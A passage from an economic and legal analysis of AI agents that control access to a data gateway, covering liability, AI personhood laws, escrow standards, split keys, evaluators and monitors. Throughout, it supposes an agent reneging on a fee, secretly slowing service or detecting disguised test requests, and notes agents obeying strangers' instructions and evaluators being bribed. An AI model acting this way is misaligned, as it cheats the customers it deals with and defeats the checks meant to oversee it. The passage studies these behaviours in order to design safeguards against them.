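| Principal abroad | No | If the insurer is local | No | If the company's assets are local | If the agent's assets are local |

**Strict liability** would change less for broken contracts than for other harms, because a party that breaks a contract usually owes damages whether or not it was careless. It would help B mainly where there is no contract, as in Moffatt's case, or where A exceeded its authority. But if A's principal had to honour every promise, B could exploit the rule by talking A into a fee of zero. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues found that agents on live systems sometimes followed instructions from strangers. Any such rule would need an exception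 like the Model Law's for acts that the other side should have known the principal did not expect.

**Compulsory insurance**, which drivers must carry in many countries, deals directly with insolvency but is poorly suited to hold-up. If A charges 21 and the insurer refunds 11 to B, A's principal keeps the full 21 and pays only a premium. If the policy excludes deliberate breaches, as insurers would want, B gets nothing in the very case it worries about. The law could require the insurer to pay B first and then collect from the principal. Insurers would then have good reason to check how an agent is instructed and to charge more for one with a history of complaints. They also see claims from many customers, so they could detect a pattern of small overcharges that no single customer would sue over.

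**Registration** would let B find out whom to sue. Kolt and colleagues compare it with the way society treats corporations, and suggest registering AI models and identifying particular systems. B would need the register to link A to its principal. Registration would also help honest newcomers, because they could register on their first day and B would have less reason to refuse agents it doesn't know. Agents would need technical standards for proving which entry is their own, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Registration would do little to help B recover its losses if A's principal has no money.

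**A separate company** could own the gateway and a bank account, with A handling the daily business. Companies can already own property, sue and be sued, so this requires no change in the law. The company would remain bound by the fee of 10 even if its owner replaced the model behind A or restarted it without its records. B would also have direct access to a defendant named in the contract.

A company can protect its owner from customers' claims, because shareholders normally lose only what they have invested. Suppose the company rents the gateway from its owner and keeps 6 in the bank. A overcharges ten customers by 11 each, and the company passes the 110 to its owner before anyone gets to court. The customers are left to share 6. Courts can sometimes reverse such payments or make the owner pay, but that takes a second, harder lawsuit. B should therefore ask for a guarantee from the owner,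 or a deposit held by code, before it spends its 8. Without either, a promise from the owner protects B better than a promise from the company.

### Should an AI agent answer for itself?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights under private law, which covers contracts, property and lawsuits between private parties. In Kolt and colleagues' summary of the argument, these rights could let humans and AI systems make credible commitments to each other, which would promote stability and safety. Schelling made a similar point about corporations, whose "right" to be sued allows others to rely on their promises. An AI system that owns property has something to lose by breaking its word, and if it can also sue, it can rely on what people promise in return.

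The argument is strongest for AI systems that pursue goals of their own and might otherwise come into conflict with people. A, by contrast, carries out its principal's instructions. If the law made A the debtor in place of its principal, B could no longer sue the principal, which has a business, and could sue only A, which has whatever the principal left in its account. The principal could keep A's balance at 6 and collect the rest as a management fee. Losing the 6 would deter A only if its instructions gave it a reason to avoid the loss.

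Treating AI agents as legal persons also raises a problem that companies don't, because an operator can copy an agent. Suppose A's operator starts ten copies. If each copy is a separate person, the one that made a promise can disappear, and the other nine aren't bound by it. If all ten are the same person, one copy's mistake can use up the money that backs the others' promises.

The law could keep legal personhood from shielding the principal by holding the principal liable as well, so that B could claim against both A's assets and the principal's. This would leave B better off, but only slightly when the principal is solvent and easy to find. Legal personhood would matter most for an agent with no accountable principal, such as one that keeps running after its owner's death. Such an agent's promises now bind nobody, but if it could own money and be sued, B would at least have a claim against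 that money.

A more limited change would impose legal duties on AI systems without giving them rights. Kolt and colleagues mention this possibility but note that it may still require treating the systems as legal actors. The duty would be of little use to B if A has no property, since a court could find that A broke its word but couldn't collect anything from it.

### Laws against AI personhood

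AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four American states that have ruled out AI personhood: Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, which acted between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that Tennessee's bill had passed the legislature, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in June. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March, 94 to 2.

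According to *Idaho Legislation*, Idaho denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further. They would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm, AI Frontiers reports.

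Supporters of laws denying AI personhood see AI as a tool. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Some also want to keep people accountable, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. Accountability is the better argument for access seekers, because a ban makes it harder for A's principal to say that A alone is to blame, as Rivers thought Air Canada was saying about its chatbot. But Air Canada lost without a ban, and UNCITRAL's drafters reached the same position by treating automated systems as tools. These laws mostly confirm what courts would probably decide anyway.

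These statutes add an obstacle to proposals like Salib and Goldstein's. The Regulatory Review criticises them for closing the question permanently, which overstates the point, because a legislature can repeal its own statute. The article on the Effective Altruism Forum is more cautious. It argues that declaring that AI can't be conscious would be especially unwise, but it treats legal personhood as a harder question, with costs and benefits, on which lawmakers should avoid a lasting decision now. Consciousness and legal personhood are separate questions, since corporations are legal persons and nobody thinks they are conscious.

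A state can deny A legal personhood and still let A's owner limit their liability through a company that A runs in practice. Idaho's statute preserves the legal status of corporations and other business entities that the state recognised before July 2022. This presumably means kinds of entity, because otherwise the status of every company formed later would be in doubt. Barring AI systems from corporate office would stop A from becoming a director, but a human director could still approve whatever A recommends. Requiring companies run this way to hold a minimum amount of money would protect B more than a ban on personhood does.

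### Agents that follow the law themselves

Kolt and colleagues propose "legal alignment", in which developers build AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. This doesn't require creating a new legal person, and they don't offer it as a substitute for holding people liable. In one of their examples, an AI assistant that handles a user's money acts only within a defined scope, avoids conflicts of interest and asks the user when it is unsure. If A worked this way, it would check with its principal before promising a fee below 12, which would prevent a dispute about its authority.

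Contract law is an awkward standard for keeping promises. Many lawyers hold that a party may break a contract if it pays damages, so an agent could follow the law and still renege. Rizner and Krzus found that leading models give very different advice on when to break a contract. Kolt and colleagues accept that the law sets only a minimum for good conduct. An agent's principal would have to hold it to a higher standard.

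They also want outsiders to be able to examine the specifications and system prompts that govern AI systems in use. B normally can't see whether A is prompted to honour its contracts. With this access, B could read A's instructions before spending its 8, but A's principal could still rewrite them the next day.

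## Designs for binding access rules

A promise recorded only in instructions that A's principal can rewrite gives B little protection. Training the promise into the model has a similar weakness because, as Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a user who dislikes what the agent is about to do can shut it down. They call any mechanism that can enforce a commitment a commitment device. They expect software devices to be more useful for agents in the short term than legal threats or social norms, because nobody knows how reliably agents respond to those. To protect B, a device has to act on the gateway or on the principal's money.

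### Options and leases

A's principal can make an option to buy access for 10 self-executing by letting a program issue keys to the gateway until a fixed date. If B sends 10 to the program, the program sends B a key and passes the money on. This works only if the gateway accepts the program's keys and A's principal can't change that.

When the controller invests by adapting its facility to one customer, the option must also rule out a later sale. Code enforces this poorly, because a program can refuse to sell after the option lapses, but the two parties can still write a second contract. A penalty on late buying could help. At the option price of 15 used in the experiments, the buyer gains 14 by letting the option lapse, so a penalty above 14 would lead it to use the option. But once the option has lapsed, both sides gain from hiding a late sale, so neither has a reason to report it.

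A lease gives B access for a fixed period that A cannot end early. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to manage copies of files. A server that had leased a file to a client needed the client's consent to change the file until the lease ran out. A gateway can do something similar with a signed key that carries an end date. If the gateway checks only the signature and the date, not a list of cancelled keys, A has no ordinary way to cancel the key.

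The lease should last at least eight months, the time B needs to earn back its investment of 8 at the agreed fee. But security engineers usually want keys to expire within hours, because a thief can use a stolen key until it expires. The lease therefore needs a clause that lets A suspend the key in an emergency and extends the lease by the days lost. Someone also has to judge whether the emergency was real. Even then, a lease can't stop A's principal from switching off the server.

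### Escrow protects the fee, not the investment

Many of the payment systems built for agents rely on escrow, in which a program holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) set out one version in *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs programs:

1. The client creates a job that names a provider, an evaluator and an expiry date.
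2. The client and provider agree on a price, and the client pays it into the program.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as a digital fingerprint of a file.
4. The evaluator approves the work, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund.

The escrow protects B from paying for nothing, but it doesn't protect the 8 that B spends on adapting its system. Suppose B puts 10 into escrow and adapts its system, and A then refuses to open the gateway unless B pays another 11 on the side. If B refuses, it gets back the 10 but not the 8, so B pays the 11, as it would have without the escrow.

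Buyers often make smaller purchases without escrow. The x402 protocol lets software pay for individual web requests, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) lists access to data and computing among the things agents can buy this way. According to the conference slides *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026), the protocol handled 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million in 30 days, or about 32 cents each. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that in the direct form of payment, the seller gets the money immediately. B risks very little on each request, but A can quote a new price on the next one. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes adding refunds and delayed delivery, using an escrow that Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025. The escrow holds the buyer's money for a limited time, after which the buyer can reclaim it alone, but the seller still has no money at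 stake.

To deter hold-up, A's principal has to deposit money that it loses if A reneges. The core of ERC-8183 has no such deposit, but a client can attach a program, called a hook, that runs before or after most steps. In one of the standard's examples, a hook requires the provider to hand over tokens before it can submit its work. A hook could likewise block B's payment until A's principal has deposited 20. However, the refund after expiry skips the hook so that a faulty hook can't lock up the client's money. A could therefore do nothing until the job expired and keep its deposit, unless the hook also gave B a separate way to claim it.

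The designer must also decide who receives a forfeited deposit. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a system in which agents deposit a stake for each task and lose it to a common treasury if they fail. Under that rule, B would get no compensation. If B received the whole deposit, it would profit from a false accusation. Paying B only its proven loss and destroying the rest avoids both problems and leaves no third party for A to bribe.

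### Splitting the key

The parties can arrange that A can't change the fee alone, instead of punishing A for changing it. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a way to do this. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, with a randomly chosen slope of 3, and give three parties one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and reveal the 7. One point alone is compatible with any secret, at least in the version that computers use, which does the arithmetic with remainders.

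The secret could also be the key that changes the gateway's price list, with one share each for A's principal, B's principal and a neutral party. A can't raise the fee alone, but if A's costs jump, A and B can still agree on a new fee without asking anyone else. The danger is that the neutral party can side with either of them. A gains 11 from a fee of 21, so it could offer the neutral party up to 11 for its share. B could offer up to 10 for help in cutting the fee to zero.

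A split key also protects some resources better than others. If B already holds an encrypted copy of a dataset, two shares of the key can decrypt it whether or not A cooperates. Access to a live feed, however, depends on A's machines continuing to answer requests, which a split key can't ensure.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further by restricting everything the agent does. The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through it. Before each tool use, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the contract's terms will still hold afterwards, whatever the tool returns. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The contract requires a rating of at least 7 and the hotel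 is rated 5, so the Airlock blocks the booking. Likewise, if a term capped B's fee at 10 for a year, A could never prove that a fee of 21 was allowed.

The guarantee covers hostile agents too, because it doesn't depend on why the agent acts. It requires an accurate description of what each tool does, and it binds A's principal only if the principal has no other way into the gateway. A term can block an action more easily than it can force one. An agent that leaves B's requests unanswered doesn't have to prove anything, and at the deadline the Airlock refunds B's fee but not its 8. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems by computer, but they leave open whether agents can find the proofs in time, how often contracts will fail to capture what the parties meant, and how to design deposits.

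### Who says that a breach occurred?

*The Agent Economy* (2026) claims that a program on a blockchain can serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court system at once. This is true only for a narrow class of disputes, because a court also finds facts, whereas a program acts on whatever someone reports to it. Chan and colleagues' main reservation about such programs is that they don't work for agreements about the physical world unless a reliable digital source reports what happened there.

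For some tasks, a cryptographic proof can replace the witness. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a forum post, outlines an escrow that pays out when the seller proves that it ran the agreed computation. That would suit B if it were buying calculations, but the proof doesn't show that A's answer reached B, or that it arrived within half a second.

Logs have a similar gap. If B signs its requests and A signs its replies, each can later prove what the other sent. But neither can prove that the other sent nothing, because a missing reply could mean that A never answered or that B discarded the answer. An independent relay could record the requests and replies, but both agents would have to trust it.

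Most current systems therefore appoint an evaluator. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems and standards for agent commerce. Seven ensured that approved work met the agreed terms, but only under extra assumptions, such as trust in a particular party. The other five did not ensure it at all. None fully guaranteed that an honest provider could get good work approved. Under ERC-8183, for instance, if the evaluator refuses to act, the client gets a refund at expiry and the provider goes unpaid. The client may also act as its own evaluator, so B could use the gateway for the agreed period and then reject the work.

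An outside evaluator can be corrupt. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists four attacks:

- The provider bribes the evaluator.
- An attacker floods the pool of evaluators with fake identities.
- One owner secretly controls both the provider and the evaluator.
- An attacker slips in its own evaluator while the program is still assigning one.

A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion forum suggests that evaluators should also deposit a stake, and that the program should assign them at random, with better odds for larger stakes. To deter bribery, an evaluator's expected loss from being caught must exceed the bribe. If A has 20 on deposit, it will pay up to 20 for a false all-clear. If bribery is detected half the time, the evaluator needs a stake above 40. With a panel of three that decides by majority, A must split the 20 between two members, so a stake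 of just over 20 each is enough. The panel adds less protection if its members run on the same model, because Sun and colleagues warn that they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a certifier from the early web, as a warning. It certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them, and a 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. In the laboratory experiments on neutral judges, third parties likewise stopped protecting investors once the other side chose them and their income depended on being chosen.

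A certifier can send its own test requests instead of relying on either party's account. A must not be able to tell these requests from B's. Otherwise it could answer the tests quickly and B slowly, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test.

### Rules for every user

All of these devices bind A to B alone. Regulators of power lines, pipelines and telephone networks have usually made rules that cover everyone who needs the facility. The most complete American example is Order 888, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued in 1996. Many utilities owned both power plants and the only lines that rival plants could use, as Otter Tail had. Otter Tail had exploited that position. The table shows how the rules in Order 888, and some from related orders and statutes, would apply to a gateway.

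| Rule | Power lines | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Published terms | The utility files its charges and conditions with FERC, where anyone can read them | A posts its fee, speed limits and queue rules |
| Equal treatment | The utility uses its lines for its own wholesale trades on the same terms as rivals | A's principal's products join the same queue as B |
| Cost-based fees | FERC reviews charges against the cost of the lines | The fee covers running costs and a share of the building cost |
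| Notice | The utility normally gives 60 days' notice of new charges, and long-term customers may renew | A announces changes in advance, and B may renew its lease |
| Separation | Staff who run the lines work apart from staff who trade power | The agent that runs the gateway shares no data with the one that runs the rival product |

Utilities could evade the rules because they calculated the spare capacity on each line themselves. A utility could tell a rival that a line was full and then find space for its own trades. FERC concluded in 1999 that utilities could still discriminate after separating their staff, and it encouraged them to hand their lines to independent regional operators. In 2007 it ordered them to calculate spare capacity by consistent, published methods. Congress had by then raised the maximum penalty to $1 million a day for each violation. In one of the first settlements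 after that increase, the South Carolina utility group SCANA paid $9 million because a subsidiary had used transmission meant for its local customers to support sales elsewhere.

A can refuse access to its gateway by claiming that the gateway is overloaded, much as a network owner can claim to have no spare capacity. If only A can measure the load, other agents can't check whether it is treating them equally. Separation may be easier to check for agents than for employees, because a log can show which files each agent could read, whereas employees can share information in unrecorded conversations. But the same principal writes both agents' instructions, and it can give the gateway's agent a seemingly neutral rule that favours the principal's own product.

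Owners of patents on technical standards make a similar promise to a whole class of manufacturers. Once every manufacturer has built a patented method into its products, the owner can charge far more than it could have before. Standards bodies therefore usually ask owners to promise to license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Two patent disputes show how much the wording of a promise matters. In 1994 National Semiconductor promised to license a method for connecting network equipment to anyone for a single payment of $1,000, and the method became part of an Ethernet standard. The patents later passed to Negotiated Data Solutions, which demanded more. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, by three votes to two, required the company to offer the original terms. The promise still applied after the patents changed owners, and its definite price left little to argue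 about. Motorola, by contrast, had promised only reasonable terms for patents on wireless networking and video. It asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each product, which Microsoft put at over $4 billion a year. A judge decided in 2013 that about $1.8 million a year was reasonable, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2015, nearly five years after Microsoft sued. Microsoft could enforce the promise even though Motorola had made it to the standards bodies, not to Microsoft.

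A rule that A must charge everyone the same fee can protect B even if A hasn't promised a particular fee. Suppose ten customers want access and four have already adapted. The other six will adapt only at a fee of 14 or less. A fee of 21 brings in 84 from the four, while a fee of 14 brings in 140 from all ten. A therefore earns more by keeping the fee low enough to attract the other six, though B only breaks even at 14. The protection fails once seven of the ten have adapted, because a fee of 21 then brings in 147. Even before that, A will try to get around the rule, for example by offering new customers a discount.

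### Identity, logs and the agent that no longer exists

Equal terms and deposits cover only the cases that someone anticipated and wrote down. In other cases, B relies on A's principal wanting to protect its reputation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as an asset that an agent can put up as collateral, but it is poor collateral if its owner can abandon it.

A large registration deposit doesn't necessarily stop someone from cheating, leaving and registering under a new name. *AgentCity* requires 1,000 units by default, but an agent with no unfinished work gets them back when it leaves. The cheater loses only the interest, about 4 units for a month at 5% a year. People can also buy reputations, because ERC-8004, a companion standard that records agents' identities and customers' feedback, represents each identity as a token that its owner can sell. Liu accepts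 that nothing can stop one person from running several identities, and relies on each new one starting without a reputation.

Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company. An intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when somebody has a claim, as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Each running copy of the agent, and any sub-agent it creates, would have an identifier that connects its actions to that name. Liu proposes that both sides keep a ledger that they can add to but not edit, and that a change to a promise counts only when both have signed it. B would hold A's signature on the fee of 10, whatever has happened to the copy of A that agreed to it.

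In *Agent Contracts* (January 2026), Ye and Tan explain why penalties should not fall only on the agent. Older theories of commitment assumed that an agent would last, so others could punish it for breaking a promise and it would then behave differently. If a language-model agent is gone after a single task, penalising it afterwards changes nobody's behaviour.

Their framework halts agents that exceed their limits instead of punishing them. Each agent gets a budget of computing and other resources, a time limit and criteria for success. A monitor outside the agent checks consumption after every action and can halt the agent without its cooperation. The orchestrator, the system that divided up the work and the budget, bears responsibility, and a log records what happened. On 70 programming problems, agents under these limits used 90% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than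 agents without them. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for agents without limits, a difference that could be due to chance.

The monitor can't interrupt a single call to the model, because it receives the token count only when the call returns. In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Access seekers face a more serious problem, because halting an agent works when the harm comes from doing too much, and a controller usually reneges by doing too little. If a monitor halts A for slowing B's requests, the gateway closes and B loses all access. A contract for access needs a standby operator that can take over the gateway, and a penalty that reaches the controller's principal, which will still exist after the agent is gone.

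### A rule set for the gateway

Suppose that the access B wants lasts a year. The parties could combine the devices as follows:

1. The contract names A's principal as the debtor. Every copy of A signs its messages with a key registered to that principal, and each new copy inherits the ledger.
2. A promises 1,000 requests a minute, with 95% of replies within half a second, and puts its principal's own products in the same queue.
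3. The lease runs for twelve months from the day B finishes adapting. A may suspend B only during an attack on the gateway, and the lost days go on the end.
4. B pays its 10 into escrow, and the program releases a twelfth to A's principal each month.
5. A's principal deposits 20 before B starts adapting. If A raises the fee or cancels the key, it loses the whole deposit. For a slow month it loses 2, then 4, then 8, then whatever remains, and it must refill the deposit after each fine.
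6. A panel of three, drawn at random and paid a flat fee by both sides, sends disguised test requests and rules on breaches. B receives its proven loss and the program destroys the rest.

The monthly payments keep A's temptation to demand more small. If B had paid the full 10 in advance, it would save nothing by leaving, and A could demand almost 22 more. With the fee still in escrow, A can demand at most 12 more, and the demand for 21 that B has faced throughout brings A an extra 11.

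Suppose the panel convicts A in 80% of real breaches, and never wrongly convicts it of a breach that would leave a signed record, such as taking a higher fee. If A earns 10 by keeping its word and could earn a fee of 21 by breaking it, the deposit must be at least 11/0.8, or 13.75. With a deposit of 20, breaking its word earns A an average of 21 − 16 = 5, compared with 10 for keeping it.

Slow service is harder to judge, so suppose the panel also wrongly condemns 5% of honest months. If slowing B down is worth 11 a year to A, it is worth about 0.92 a month. With a first fine of 2, A pays on average 1.5 more in a cheating month than in an honest one, which is more than it gains, so even the smallest fine deters it. Judging each month separately makes the small first fines that Ostrom observed among irrigators effective against an agent that cares only about money. The principal's count of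 offences carries over to each new copy of A, so restarting A doesn't return the fine to its lowest level.

The scheme costs even an honest controller money. A's principal can expect to pay about 1.6 a year in undeserved fines and, at 5%, to lose another 1 in interest on the 20 it locks up. That leaves 7.4 of the fee, before deducting a share of the panel's pay. If each customer must also cover 6 of the cost of building the gateway, 1.4 remains. Some controllers would ask for a higher fee, and B could accept anything up to 14.

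A can still hold B up without breaking any of these rules. Halfway through B's adaptation, A's principal announces a "live" feed for 11 a year and moves the up-to-the-minute data there. B's original feed stays fast and answers every request, but its data are now a day old. The principal also charges its own product 11 for the live feed, which costs the principal nothing because it is paying itself. Every test request passes, and the panel finds no breach.

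Suppose day-old data are worth only 9 to B. Once B has spent 8 on adapting, walking away leaves it with −8, keeping the original feed leaves it with 9 − 10 − 8 = −9, and buying the live feed leaves it with 22 − 10 − 11 − 8 = −7. B therefore buys the live feed, and A's principal collects 21 and gets its deposit back.

B could have asked for a promise of fresh data, but A could then move some other valuable feature, such as the most detailed records, to a new product. A broader term could entitle B to the best feed A offers anyone, at no extra charge. That would stop the attack, but A could never charge B more for a real improvement, so it would have less reason to make one.
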